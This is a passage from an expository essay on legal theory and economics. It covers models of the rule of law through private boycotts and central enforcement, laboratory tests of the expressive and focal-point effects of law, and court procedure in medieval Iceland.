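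The trader needs to know this month's rules before making this month's deliveries. If the elders rewrote the rules at the start of every month, an attentive trader could still comply. A boycotter needs the rules to stay the same for much longer, because he loses from a boycott at once and benefits over many later months. If R covers half of Omar's grievances, he needs three months, after discounting, to recover what he loses by joining. If it covers only a fifth, he needs eight months.

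The proof assumes that R stays the same forever, although it allows a small chance that a buyer's needs will drift away from it. Hadfield and Weingast say this longer horizon departs from earlier legal theory, which asked only how long rules must last for people to obey them.

They claim no such novelty for prospectivity, the requirement that rules exist before the acts they govern. The proof assumes it by letting the trader consult R before each delivery. The buyers care about it only because a boycott can't deter an act that becomes wrongful after it is done.

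### Comparison with Fuller's eight requirements

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out the best-known list of this kind in *The Morality of Law* (1964), through the story of a king called Rex who keeps failing to make law. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists the eight failures, most of which would also spoil a boycott in the oil market.

| How a ruler fails to make law | What happens to the boycott |
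|---|---|
| Decides each issue ad hoc, without rules | Omar can't tell whether his future complaints will count |
| Doesn't make the rules available | Buyers don't know which acts to boycott over |
| Abuses retroactive rules | The trader can't avoid acts that become wrongful later |
| Makes rules that people can't understand | Buyers read them differently, so an absence tells Ruth little |
| Makes rules that contradict each other | Ruth and Omar may follow different ones |
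| Demands the impossible | Buyers go without oil over acts that no threat could prevent |
| Changes the rules too often | Boycotters don't recover their costs |
| Announces one rule and applies another | Buyers can't predict the rulings |

Hadfield and Weingast's 2014 list includes counterparts to all of these except the demand for the impossible, probably because the trader in their model can always deliver good oil by spending 35. Their list also includes a final arbiter, neutral reasoning and an open process. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, had already argued for hearings and reasoned decisions because they respect human dignity.

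Fuller asked what people need in order to follow rules, and thought that governing by rules respects them as responsible agents. Hadfield and Weingast ask what people need in order to punish together, so on their account a ruler who could punish everyone without help would not need the attributes they list. They say that they derive these attributes, while philosophers rely on intuition or prior moral commitments. That claim is fair for stability and for the coverage of both buyers, but their case for neutrality and open hearings is itself mostly informal reasoning about what buyers would probably want.

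### People whose help nobody needs

Suppose there is a third customer, a labourer called Ines, and a boycott by any two customers still deters the trader. Ruth and Omar can support rules under which cheating Ines isn't wrongful. Ines keeps buying because her boycott alone can't deter the trader. Hadfield and Weingast draw the same conclusion from an example with two members of an elite and a peasant. The other attributes don't protect Ines, since a rule against cheating landowners can be public, clear and stable, and neutral elders can apply it impersonally.

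Ines would gain protection if the trader expected only two of the three customers next month and couldn't tell which two. A boycott might then depend on her, so R would have to serve her well enough to win her support.

In 2014, Hadfield and Weingast renamed this attribute universality and wrote that it requires eliminating systems of privilege. They qualified this in a footnote, because R has to protect only the people essential to enforcement. Universality would then rule out privileges among the enforcers but permit a class system beneath them.

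Gowder finds this pattern in history. In classical Athens, citizen men had the wealth, arms and organization to make officials obey the law, and even the poorest of them had equal legal rights. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had neither that power nor equal rights. Gowder says the United States had the rule of law only for white people before the abolition of slavery and, to a lesser extent, under the later segregation laws.

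Gowder also argues that law that serves more people should last longer, because it can survive shifts in power. Suppose a king depends on nobles for his army, and the law protects only the nobles. If the king acquires his own army, the nobles may need the merchants' help to make him obey the law, but the merchants have little reason to defend a law that doesn't protect them. If the law had already protected both groups, they could have resisted together. This gives a ruling class a weak reason to extend legal protection to others. Gowder acknowledges that larger groups are harder to organize, that elites may fight harder for laws that greatly favour them, and that an unequal order can last for centuries if nobody tests it.

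People may also reject laws that treat them as inferiors, even when those laws leave them materially better off. Gowder cites the revolutionary wing of the American civil rights movement as an example. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model care only about their purchases, so they can't react this way, and the model may overstate how quietly an excluded class will put up with its position. However angry the members of that class are, though, they may still lack the power to punish.

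*Blogging the ARPS*, a blog commentary, raises a related objection to *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, arguing that the theory explains legal order better than it explains the rule of law. A country can have fair courts while its officials imprison people without trial. On this view, the rule of law requires that all official power operate within the law and that police and administrators be honest. The oil market case supports the objection, because the elders could rule perfectly on short measure and the boycotts would work just as well even if the mayor's men were beating people in the street.

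### How a town chooses its classifier

The largest gap in the model is that it does not explain how R is chosen, which Hadfield and Weingast leave to future work. They assume that several bodies, such as village elders or the Archbishop of Hamburg, are already available to classify conduct, and that the first boycotter names one of them.

Many bodies could meet the model's conditions when each buyer expects the other to join a boycott. Suppose Ruth prefers the merchants' guild and Omar prefers the elders. Each would accept either body, but a boycott fails if they consult different ones. They still face the coordination problem that R was supposed to solve, except that they now have to agree on whom to consult.

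Hadfield and Weingast expect competition to favour bodies with clear rules and open procedures, since a buyer starting a boycott wants a body that others will accept. But while these bodies compete, buyers may follow different ones and boycott over different acts. The bodies would also compete for people whose boycotts matter, so they would have little reason to try to attract Ines.

Some towns may have no suitable body to choose. Hadfield and Weingast write that this could happen because people's private judgments differ too much, transactions are too complex to classify consistently, or bribes make rulings erratic. A well-designed new court can also fail because people don't know whether others will follow it or keep to the old customs. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that many foreign-funded projects to build the rule of law failed because they paid too little attention to the rules people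 already followed. Gowder likewise argues that a constitution can create independent judges on paper, but that their rulings will have no effect unless enough people are already committed to enforcing them.

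## Theories of law as commands backed by punishment

Most people think of law as something a government enforces. The English legal philosopher John Austin made this into a theory in 1832. He defined a law as a command from a sovereign, and a command as a wish backed by a threat of harm. A sovereign is a person or body that most people habitually obey and that habitually obeys nobody else. Austin would have classed the oil boycotts as morality, along with other rules that only public opinion enforces.

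*Law, Coercion, and Expression* (Rasmusen 2015) places Austin in a tradition that runs from Jeremy Bentham to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes and the economist Gary Becker. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts would do to him. In 1968 Becker turned the bad man's concern into a calculation. Suppose the trader saves 35 by cheating and a constable catches one cheat in four. A fine of F then costs a cheat 0.25F on average, so any fine above 140 deters a trader who cares only about average profit. If the constable catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 350. A town can therefore hire fewer constables if it raises its fines, as long as traders can pay them.

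A constable avoids several problems with boycotts. A large enough fine deters cheating even when the trader saves so much by cheating that a joint boycott would not. Ruth doesn't have to guess what Omar thinks of the rules, and neither of them has to go without oil. The town can pay the constable from taxes, so nobody can leave the neighbours to pay for enforcement.

### Hart's objections and Schauer's reply

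H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a robber also gives orders backed by threats, yet nobody regards a demand for a wallet as law. Laws usually bind the people who make them, and they remain in force when the sovereign changes. Many laws carry no threat of punishment. The law of wills, for example, lets people leave a house to a nephew, and someone who ignores its formalities fails to make a valid will but isn't punished.

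Hart's alternative divides law into primary rules, which tell people how to behave, and secondary rules, which settle how to make, change and enforce the primary ones. The most important secondary rule is the rule of recognition, the test officials use to decide whether a rule counts as law, such as whether Parliament enacted it. On Hart's account, officials don't need a further sovereign to threaten them into following this test, because they accept it as a standard for their work and criticize colleagues who depart from it.

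Frederick Schauer replied in *The Force of Law* (2015) that coercion may not be essential to law but is present in practically every real legal system. He thinks studying what legal systems are typically like is more useful than searching for what every conceivable one must have. Even the law of wills depends on force if a disappointed son refuses to leave the house. Schauer also doubts the importance of Hart's "puzzled man", who wants to do right and looks to the law to find out how. Rasmusen adds that most people first decide what is moral, then check whether the law will punish them for it.

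The same doubt applies to officials. A judge who follows the law when it agrees with the judge's own politics gives little evidence of accepting it. The best evidence would come from how officials act when they want to break a rule and know they would go unpunished. Rasmusen describes such a case, in which the US Treasury Secretary excuses one taxpayer from paying. Under American rules on who may sue, no other taxpayer could challenge this in court. The excused taxpayer would still legally owe the money, so Holmes was wrong to equate law with what courts will do. But the example gives no reason to expect the Secretary to collect the money.

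Schauer counts shaming, loss of reputation and expulsion from cooperative relations as coercion. This makes it easier to find coercion in every legal system, but it also means a town where households enforce the law by boycott has coercive law without a sovereign. Schauer's evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the view that law needs sanctions than to Austin's view that a sovereign must impose them.

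### Who makes the officials comply?

Becker's calculation depends on the chance of being caught, which depends on the constable. The constable might prefer to stay indoors, or might accept 50 from the trader to not impose a fine of 140. The town could appoint an inspector to watch the constable, but the inspector could take bribes too. In 1974, Becker and George Stigler suggested paying enforcers so well that they would fear dismissal, but whoever dismisses them also needs a reason to act.

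In an extract published by ThePrint, the economist Kaushik Basu criticizes traditional law and economics for assuming that police, tax officers and judges would do their jobs, which they often don't. In his keynote address *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu (2018) reports that 54% of the subsidized grain in India's public distribution system leaked out in 2004–05, and 44% still did three years later.

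Basu also asks why a driver who used to drive at 120 kilometres an hour on a German autobahn would slow down when the government introduced a limit of 100 in 1973. The usual answer is that drivers now risk punishment for speeding. But a new law is only "ink on paper". The police could physically stop fast drivers before the law, and they can still ignore them after it.

To show what the law can change, Basu adds an officer to a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat.

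| | Both cooperate | One cheats | Both cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer does nothing** | Players 7 each, officer 0 | Cheat 8, other player 1, officer 2 | Players 2 each, officer 2 |
| **Officer fines cheats** | Players 7 each, officer 1 | Cheat 6, other player 1, officer 1 | Players 0 each, officer 1 |

If the players expect the officer to do nothing, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The officer then does better by leaving them alone, perhaps because cheats share their takings with the officer. If the players expect fines, each does better by cooperating, and the officer prefers to keep enforcing. Both patterns are equilibria. A law against cheating can lead everyone to expect the second pattern without changing any of the payoffs, and once they expect it, nobody gains by departing from it.

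This removes the regress because the officer no longer needs a superior outside the game. In a real state the circle also includes judges, ministers and jailers, who all act partly on what they expect from one another. Basu's answer doesn't explain why a new law changes expectations in one country and is ignored in another. Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested his idea in an experiment that manipulated participants' beliefs about their legal environment. They concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law isn't enough by itself to move a country towards the desired equilibrium.

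### Laws as cheap talk

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, make the same argument about what they call the Game of Life, which includes all people and everything they could physically do. They imagine a country where everybody pays 12.27% of their income in tax. Judges jail people who don't pay, and other officials dismiss or jail judges who refuse. If this behavior is an equilibrium with a tax law, it is also an equilibrium without one, because the law gives nobody any new abilities. Laws are therefore cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Mailath and colleagues set aside the guilt or fear of God that a law might arouse.

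On one definition, people have authority over something if they can make it happen by what they say. A frail Mafia boss can order a murder because his underling expects others to kill anyone who disobeys. Courts can acquire authority in the same way, or because they know something that the public doesn't.

Their example of the latter is a speed limit. A prudent driver gains 1 by speeding but expects to lose 2x in fines, where x is the share of drivers who obey the limit. The loss rises with x because speeders are easier to catch when there are fewer of them. A prudent driver should therefore obey the limit only if more than half of all drivers do. Reckless drivers gain 3 by speeding, so they always speed. They make up a third of drivers in good times and two-thirds in bad times, and the chance of good times is one in four.

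Drivers know their own type but not whether times are good or bad. Being prudent is a sign of good times, so a prudent driver raises their estimate of the chance of good times from 1/4 to 2/5. If every prudent driver slowed down, each would then expect 2/5 × 2/3 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 of drivers to obey. This is just under half, so everybody speeds. A court that can observe the times can improve matters by issuing an order to slow down only when times are good. Prudent drivers who hear the order know that two-thirds of drivers are prudent, so each can safely obey if the other prudent drivers do.

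If safe driving is valuable enough to everyone, the court will be tempted to issue the order in bad times as well. But if the court always issued the order, drivers would learn nothing from it, and they would go back to speeding once they noticed. The court therefore has a reason to restrain itself even though official police issue all the fines.

### Rulers who depend on other people

In Austin's theory, the sovereign obeys nobody. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that such a ruler would struggle to find supporters, because they couldn't trust the ruler to pay them after victory.

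Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year in taxes, pays thirty captains 1 each, and discounts future income at 5% a year. Challengers, also with thirty captains, attack once every five years on average. The chance of winning a battle equals the ruler's share of all the captains on the field. Under Myerson's formulas, the ruler's position is worth about 467. Quietly cheating five captains raises it to about 471, because the other captains don't find out and keep fighting for the same pay. But if the captains meet regularly at court, one complaint can make them all desert. The ruler would then keep the whole 100 a year only until the next challenger arrived. That is worth 400, so the ruler pays everyone.

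A court of this kind makes the ruler more honest and also stronger, because captains are easier to recruit when they can trust the ruler's promises. But it protects only the captains, so a ruler who keeps every promise to them can still rob the peasants.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) asks how a larger public could restrain a government and treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a king can seize 3 units a year from either the landowners or the merchants. Each group loses 1 unit by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. When the king robs the landowners, the merchants lose 1 unit by helping them and recover nothing.

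The merchants may still help if they expect to be next. If the king would otherwise rob each group every other year, the merchants stand to lose 1.5 a year on average. At the discount factor of 0.9 used for the oil market, those future losses are equivalent to losing 13.5 today, far more than the 1 the merchants would give up to keep the two groups united. But the king can divide the groups by promising to leave the merchants alone and giving them a share of what he takes from the landowners. Weingast thinks differences like this between groups make it hard for citizens to solve the problem without help.

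They must also agree on what counts as a transgression. If the landowners regard a wartime tax as robbery and the merchants regard it as necessary, only the landowners will resist the king. A constitution can help by stating in advance what the king may not do. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists clear, public limits on rulers among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution.

Weingast applies the argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and, in later work, to the American election of 1800. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, he writes that some Federalist voters agreed with Thomas Jefferson that their own governing party had used its powers illegitimately, and that they switched sides and helped remove President John Adams. Their switch is equivalent to merchants helping landowners, although voters can have many reasons for changing parties.

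### Hadfield's reply to Schauer

Hadfield replied to Schauer in 2017, arguing that state punishment can't distinguish law from custom because groups also punish people for breaking customs. In her view, law differs from custom because an identifiable body decides how conduct is labeled. Joseph Raz had taken a position between the two. He thought all legal systems ultimately rely on force, but that private individuals could apply it as long as rules determined when they were authorized to do so.

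Hadfield's definition means medieval Iceland and classical Athens could have law without a police force, while Austin would have to call their court rulings something else. This is partly a dispute about the word "law", but Hadfield also makes a causal claim that private enforcement keeps the classifier, such as a court, to its own rules. An obedient police force will keep punishing people for a court whatever it rules, but ordinary people will stop when its rulings no longer suit them.

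Hadfield and Weingast, in *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?* (2016), conclude that a regime relying only on central enforcement "will not reliably achieve" a legal order with the legal attributes. In a passage that Lisa Austin quotes in her review for the law journal Jotwell, they explain that such a regime may still have the rule of law because of who happens to govern or how power is balanced.

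### Does central enforcement lead to rule by decree?

Even a selfish ruler with an obedient police force would still have reason to keep some attributes of law. Becker's fine can't deter a trader who doesn't know what it is for, so the ruler has reason to publish clear rules before enforcing them. The ruler has less reason to keep the rules stable, to protect people whose help the police don't need, or to obey the rules personally. The laws would therefore probably be clear but serve the ruler, who would make exceptions whenever they were useful.

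The claim is also hard to test because no ruler punishes everyone alone. The officials and captains in Basu's and Myerson's models can all refuse to act. Hadfield and Weingast count criticism, exclusion, authorized private force and help for the police as private enforcement, and even dictatorships get some of these. People who denounce their neighbours to the secret police help enforce the regime's rules, but if they do it out of fear or for a reward, their help puts little pressure on the regime to behave lawfully.

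The 2016 Econlib post that introduced the paper cites Magna Carta, which the barons forced on King John in 1215, as support for it. On this reading, the charter restated expectations about property and procedure that had developed under the common law. But the pope annulled it at John's request within about ten weeks, and the barons went to war. The episode is better evidence that powerful subjects can resist a king than that agreed rules restrain him.

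Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2018) offers some indirect support. In their model, states develop the greatest capacity when they compete continually with civil society, and despotic states develop less. But a capable state isn't necessarily a lawful one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain differently why elites sometimes come under the same laws as everyone else. In their model, this is more likely when the elite is larger, when extra effort is more productive, when there are limits on how harshly anyone can be coerced, and when non-elites have more political power. The last condition fits Hadfield's view, but the others don't depend on private enforcement.

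American history provides evidence against relying on private enforcement as a safeguard. During the Second World War, the government imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property without the due process that the Constitution guarantees. Mailath and colleagues point out that the courts, including the Supreme Court, behaved as if a different law existed. They suggest that the Supreme Court had to either approve the internment or issue a ruling that the government might have ignored. Ordinary Americans could criticize officials, sit on juries and vote, but these powers didn't protect Japanese Americans because too few people were willing to resist how the government treated them.

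Lynching is a harder case for Hadfield and Weingast because the enforcers were private citizens. In much of the country, a black man who told a white man what he thought of him might be hanged for it. The killing was legally murder, but police could expect a jury to acquit any killers they arrested. Private citizens defeated the official classification and enforced an unwritten one. Hadfield and Weingast could reply that the killers were enforcing a custom, not the law. If so, private enforcement supports the rule of law only where people already look to the official classifier.

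Lisa Austin suggests looking for further evidence in how police gather information. They increasingly obtain it from telephone companies and social media platforms, so they depend less on witnesses choosing to come forward. If Hadfield and Weingast are right, governments that gather information this way should gradually become less careful about following their own rules, unless courts or voters apply the pressure that witnesses once did.

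## Rules that work by announcement alone: theory and laboratory tests

Some rules need hardly any enforcement. If a country with no driving customs announced that everyone should drive on the right, most drivers would comply to avoid crashes, even without police. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) argued that laws often work this way, by changing what people expect of one another. He offered this as an addition to theories of punishment and accepted that private institutions can sometimes have the same effect.

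The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described in a 1960 book how he asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York City if they had been unable to arrange it. More than half named Grand Central Station, and almost all named noon. The station's only advantage over other meeting places was that people expected others to think of it, which made it a focal point. A third party can also create a focal point, for instance by putting up signs in a department store that tell separated shoppers to meet at the fountain.

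Schelling thought that a bare suggestion could guide people whose interests conflict, as well as people who want the same thing, such as shoppers who have lost each other. Suppose the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a bystander starts directing traffic. Every driver would like to go first, and the bystander cannot punish anyone. But when the bystander tells a driver to stop, the driver expects the cross traffic to move and would rather wait than crash.

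### Two claimants to one strip of land

Suppose Ruth and Omar are neighbours who both claim a strip of land between their gardens. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to insist or yield. If both yield, they share the strip. If both insist, they fight, and each loses more than the land is worth.

| | Omar yields | Omar insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
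| **Ruth insists** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Game theorists call this Hawk–Dove, or Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one neighbour insists and the other yields, and each neighbour prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each insists half the time, so they fight in one case out of four and average only 0.5 each.

Suppose the elders toss a coin and announce that the strip is Ruth's. If both neighbours would follow the coin whatever the result, each could expect an average of 1 before the toss. Afterwards Omar gets nothing, so he may be tempted to insist anyway and hope that Ruth yields. If h is the chance that Ruth insists, Omar averages 1 − h by yielding and 2 − 3h by insisting, so he should yield if h is above 1/2. By the same arithmetic, Ruth should insist if she thinks Omar is less than 50% likely to do so. If the announcement convinces both of them that Ruth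 will probably insist and Omar will probably yield, Ruth takes the strip without anyone having threatened Omar on her behalf.

The payoffs don't guarantee that people will follow the announcement. Omar insisting and Ruth yielding is still an equilibrium afterward, and if Omar is known to be stubborn, Ruth may yield despite what the elders said. Experiments are needed to find out how often people follow such announcements.

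### Testing a bare message

Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter had already found that calling something a punishment can change behaviour. They added 20 cents to the payoff of one choice, along with a 10% chance of a 200-cent "punishment", which left the choice's average value unchanged. People then chose the alternative more often. But everyone in that game was better off if they all chose the alternative, whereas most legal disputes have a loser.

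*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, working paper 2003, journal version 2005) used the payoffs in the table above, with each point worth a dollar. The 95 players were undergraduates, who also received $10 for turning up. Each played about nine rounds, each time against a different anonymous opponent. The instructions called the choices 1 and 2 and never mentioned hawks, doves or law.

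Some groups played without any message. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner before each round, in full view, to pick which player should insist and which should yield. In the remaining groups, a fellow student acting as leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters chose the leader by drawing tickets or by a quiz on a recent election. They secretly told the leader what to write, so that the recommendations matched the spinner's. The experimenters told the players they could ignore any message.

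| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| **No message** | 51% |
| **Spinner** | 65% |
| **Leader drawn at random** | 74% |
| **Leader with a top quiz score** | 76% |

The figure for the groups without a message is the share of choices that happened to match what the message would have been. All three kinds of message made a statistically significant difference. Players followed the quiz winners significantly more often than the spinner, while the gap between the random leaders and the spinner could have been chance. McAdams and Nadler took this as a sign that minimal legitimacy adds to a message's effect. The evidence is thin, because the two kinds of leader differed by only two percentage points and each condition had just two groups of students. The spinner's effect is more striking, since nobody could have thought that the spinner knew anything or had any right to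 be obeyed.

These rates still leave many failures. If the two players chose independently, both would have followed the message in 42% of pairs with the spinner and 58% with the quiz winner, compared with 26% matching by luck without a message. Players were less willing to follow a recommendation to insist than one to yield, though messages raised compliance by about the same amount for both.

### Telling people what the law is

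Because a spinner isn't a law, McAdams and Nadler (2008) ran two further experiments with invented legal disputes, reported in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*. People might obey a law because they respect it, so each dispute had two versions to separate respect from coordination. In the first, a participant's best choice depended on what the other side did. In the second, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, insisting was best whatever the other side did. Respect for law could influence choices in both versions, but a focal point could help only in the first.

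In the first experiment, 361 adults imagined that someone had stolen their kitten and sold it to an innocent buyer called Morgan. A neutral friend was looking after the cat, and both claimants had to write down whether they insisted on having it. Getting the cat was worth $400 to either claimant, and yielding while the other insisted was worth nothing. If both insisted, the friend would give the cat away. In the coordination version, the cat might then be destroyed, which counted as a $200 loss for each claimant. In the other version, it went to a responsible owner far away, which was worth $50 to each. Some participants read that the law favoured Morgan, but that a lawsuit was too expensive and the police would not act.

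In the second experiment, 92 law students were asked to negotiate a contract in which only the remedy for a breach remained open. Each side would write down its preferred remedy and put it in an envelope, and they would have a contract only if the remedies matched. In the coordination version, each side preferred a contract with the other side's remedy to no contract, while in the other version each preferred no contract. Some students read that the law would supply the other side's remedy if a contract didn't mention one, although the parties could choose a different one.

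| Share who insisted | No law favoured either side | Law favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat, coordination version** | 44% | 27% |
| **Cat, insisting always best** | 66% | 64% |
| **Contract, coordination version** | 72% | 42% |
| **Contract, insisting always best** | 90% | 78% |

In both disputes, the law made more difference when the participants needed to coordinate. That comparison is the theory's main test, but in the cat dispute the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. If the law had the same effect in both versions, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in eight. The difference in the contract dispute was significant, though that test had only 92 students across four conditions. Both disputes were also hypothetical, so participants risked no real loss by insisting.

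In the cat dispute, the 97 participants who said they had chosen what was deserved paid almost no attention to the law, even when the cat might be destroyed. Those who said they put the cat's welfare first were much more willing to yield to Morgan when the law favoured Morgan and the cat's life was at stake. A focal point therefore seems to influence people who are trying to avoid a bad outcome much more than people who feel they are in the right.

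### When the announcement fails

An announcement has no effect if one side would rather insist no matter what the other does. Ruth and Omar are in this position if the land is so valuable, or fighting does so little harm, that each would rather fight than give way. McAdams and Nadler add that people must know about the law and interpret it the same way, and that an old custom may be a stronger focal point than a new statute. If non-smokers have always put up with smoke in a restaurant, a sign forbidding it may not convince either side that the smokers will stop.

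International law is a natural place to look for the effect because no police force has authority over states. According to McAdams and Nadler, Tom Ginsburg and McAdams found in 2004 that states were most likely to comply with the International Court of Justice in cases that required coordination.

Unequal costs create a further problem. If a fight costs a neighbour F instead of the 1 in the table, that neighbour should yield when the chance of the other insisting is above 1/(1 + F) and insist when it is below. Suppose a fight costs Ruth 4, because she is frail and poor, and Omar only 0.25. Omar should yield only if he thinks Ruth is more than 80% likely to insist, while Ruth should insist only if she thinks Omar is less than 20% likely to. A ruling for Omar will therefore be easy to establish and a ruling for Ruth very hard, even though the game has the same two equilibria as it does with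 equal costs.

Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, argued against McAdams that in many social conflicts the payoffs are lopsided and people can't swap roles, so one sex or race may always be the side that yields. People coordinate on those traits without help from law, which produces a stable convention that keeps one group at a disadvantage. A bare announcement against the convention doesn't make it less dangerous for the weaker side to resist. McAdams had argued that "cranks", people who suffer little from conflict, play an important part in changing conventions. Wax thinks change comes from morally outraged underdogs who insist even when they lose by it, and that law can encourage them. On this account, the announcement works by making people more willing to bear a loss, which is closer to persuasion than to coordination.

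### Changing what people think others approve of

Law can also affect conduct by changing people's beliefs about what others approve of. A shopkeeper who knows the police would never catch him selling beer to a child might still refuse because he fears his neighbours' disapproval. This effect does not depend on a game with two equilibria, because disapproval is itself a sanction, and the law helps people decide which conduct deserves it.

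The economist Patricia Funk found evidence consistent with the idea that rules can work by announcement alone in Switzerland, where turnout fell after four cantons abolished the legal duty to vote. The fine for not voting had usually been less than a dollar. But Funk didn't measure what people thought of non-voters, so the fall could have had other causes.

The effect of law on approval is hard to measure because societies often pass laws after attitudes have changed. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) avoided this problem in *Law and Norms* by studying laws with numerical limits. Driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.081% is practically identical to driving with 0.079%, but where the limit is 0.08%, only the first is a crime. If people think others judge the two very differently, the law is the likely reason. From experiments with about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United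 States and China, they concluded that laws can change perceived social norms.

A working-paper version, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), describes the method. Participants read about acts just inside or just outside a legal limit and rated how socially appropriate each act was. They earned money for matching other people's ratings, which gave them a reason to report what others thought instead of their own opinion. Approval dropped sharply at the limit for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and carrying undeclared cash into a country, but only slightly or not at all for drink driving and speeding. Lane and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the drop was larger for offences that people regarded as deliberate and easy to detect.

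Two checks suggest that the legal limit was more than a convenient place for participants to change their ratings. This was a concern because paying people to match each other's ratings creates a coordination game. Arbitrary limits unrelated to law produced no similar drop, and participants also rated people just beyond the legal limit as less trustworthy, honest and altruistic. Lane and colleagues' explanation is that observers draw conclusions about the character of someone who breaks a well-known law for a tiny gain, because that person has shown a willingness to risk a penalty and a criminal record.

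*Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025), a preregistered survey of 2,913 people, found that law influenced perceived norms most when the situation was ambiguous. Its influence shrank when participants received more information about whether the act was acceptable. This suggests that the elders' ruling would matter more for the unfamiliar blend of oil and fat than for water sold as oil.

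People may also follow a stated rule without thinking about anyone's reaction. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) asked participants to choose between options that set payoffs for themselves and a recipient. Participants could find out at no cost how their choice would affect the recipient. When the experimenters stated a norm, participants mostly followed it, whether the norm was to benefit themselves or to make a sacrifice, and they looked up the recipient's payoffs less often. The recipient had no decision to make, so coordination can't explain why they complied. The experiment used people's tendency to do what experimenters ask as a stand-in for legal authority, but obedience to a distant council may be weaker.

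### Disputants and enforcers

Hadfield objects that McAdams explains how law coordinates the people in a dispute but neglects the people who might punish the wrongdoer. This hardly matters in the land dispute, because Ruth wants the land and so insists on it and supplies the threat herself. But in the oil trade, a boycott by Ruth alone can't deter the trader, so the elders' ruling also has to change what Omar does, although he has no quarrel with the trader.

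McAdams and Nadler partly anticipated this point in their 2008 article. They describe residents of a bay who could stop overfishing by limiting boats, catches or fishing days. The residents can punish one another by going back to overfishing, but only if they agree on what counts as a breach, and a public rule can settle that. Law does coordinate enforcers in this case, but the enforcers are also parties to the dispute, and they punish by catching more fish, which is much easier to ask of people than a boycott.

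Nadler (2017), commenting on McAdams and Schauer, argues that law rarely influences people in isolation, because their group identity gives them motives to comply. This could also apply to enforcers. If Omar cares mainly about what other innkeepers do, a ruling that only the rest of the town respects may not lead him to join a boycott.

The spinner experiment offers a hint that announcements can motivate people to enforce rules. Players rated the fairness of their opponents' choices on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 5.3 to choices that followed the message and 4.5 to choices that ignored it. They particularly objected to opponents who insisted after the message told them to yield. The players had no way to punish anyone, so the experiment can't show whether they would have paid to do so. Giving an onlooker that option, as Kamei and colleagues did in their own game, would test whether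 an arbitrary public message can also determine whom strangers punish.

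## Medieval Iceland and classical Athens: courts without police

Medieval Icelanders ran a national system of courts from about 930 to 1262 with no king, army or police. Their only public official, the Lawspeaker, recited the law and answered questions about it but couldn't enforce it. Whoever won a case had to enforce the judgment. *Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast 2013) uses its model to reinterpret historical cases of this kind. Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC had more officials, but it also left most prosecution and much of the enforcement to private citizens. Enforcement was more dangerous in both places than in the oil market, where a household that boycotts a trader goes without oil for a month. An Icelander risked his life when he enforced a judgment against an armed farmer.

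### An Icelandic case from injury to outlawry

Suppose Orm, a rich farmer, badly wounds his poorer neighbour Ketil in a quarrel over grazing. Ketil must report the attack before the third sunrise to the five uninvolved householders who live nearest the scene. Gogłoza (2020) reconstructed this procedure in *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth* from *Grágás*, the surviving collections of Icelandic law. The main manuscripts date from about 1260 to 1280, when the Commonwealth was ending or had ended, so they may partly record what their editors wanted the law to be.

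Ketil doubts that he can beat Orm alone, so he transfers his claim to Thord, a chieftain. They agree the terms in front of two witnesses, and Thord takes Ketil's place in the dispute. If Thord fails through his own fault to prosecute, he faces three years' outlawry. At least a month before the General Assembly, a yearly summer gathering of chieftains and free farmers, Thord goes to Orm's farm, or as near to it as he safely can. He summons Orm in front of witnesses and states the offence, the penalty and the court.

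At the Assembly, Thord announces the charge at the Law Rock, where speakers address the crowd. Orm has to send somebody else to defend him, because the law doesn't allow anyone who has seriously wounded a person to attend. The chieftains pick 36 farmers from their followers to form the court, and either side can have close relatives of a party removed. Nine householders from near the scene state whether, to their knowledge, Orm is guilty. Orm's side can then ask five of them to confirm any facts in his favour.

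At least 31 of the 36 judges must agree to convict. If six or more dissent, the two groups deliver opposite verdicts and the case goes to the Fifth Court, a higher court that decides by simple majority. The law fixes the sentence in advance. For a serious wound it is full outlawry, and Thord has to carry it out.

Full outlawry lasted for life. The University of Göttingen's *Law*, a glossary for students, explains that an outlaw lost his property and all legal protection, so anyone could kill him without repercussions. Lesser outlawry lasted three years, which the offender had to spend abroad. Elizabeth Walgenbach argues that the Church's practice of excommunication shaped Icelandic outlawry.

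### Why anyone would carry out the sentence

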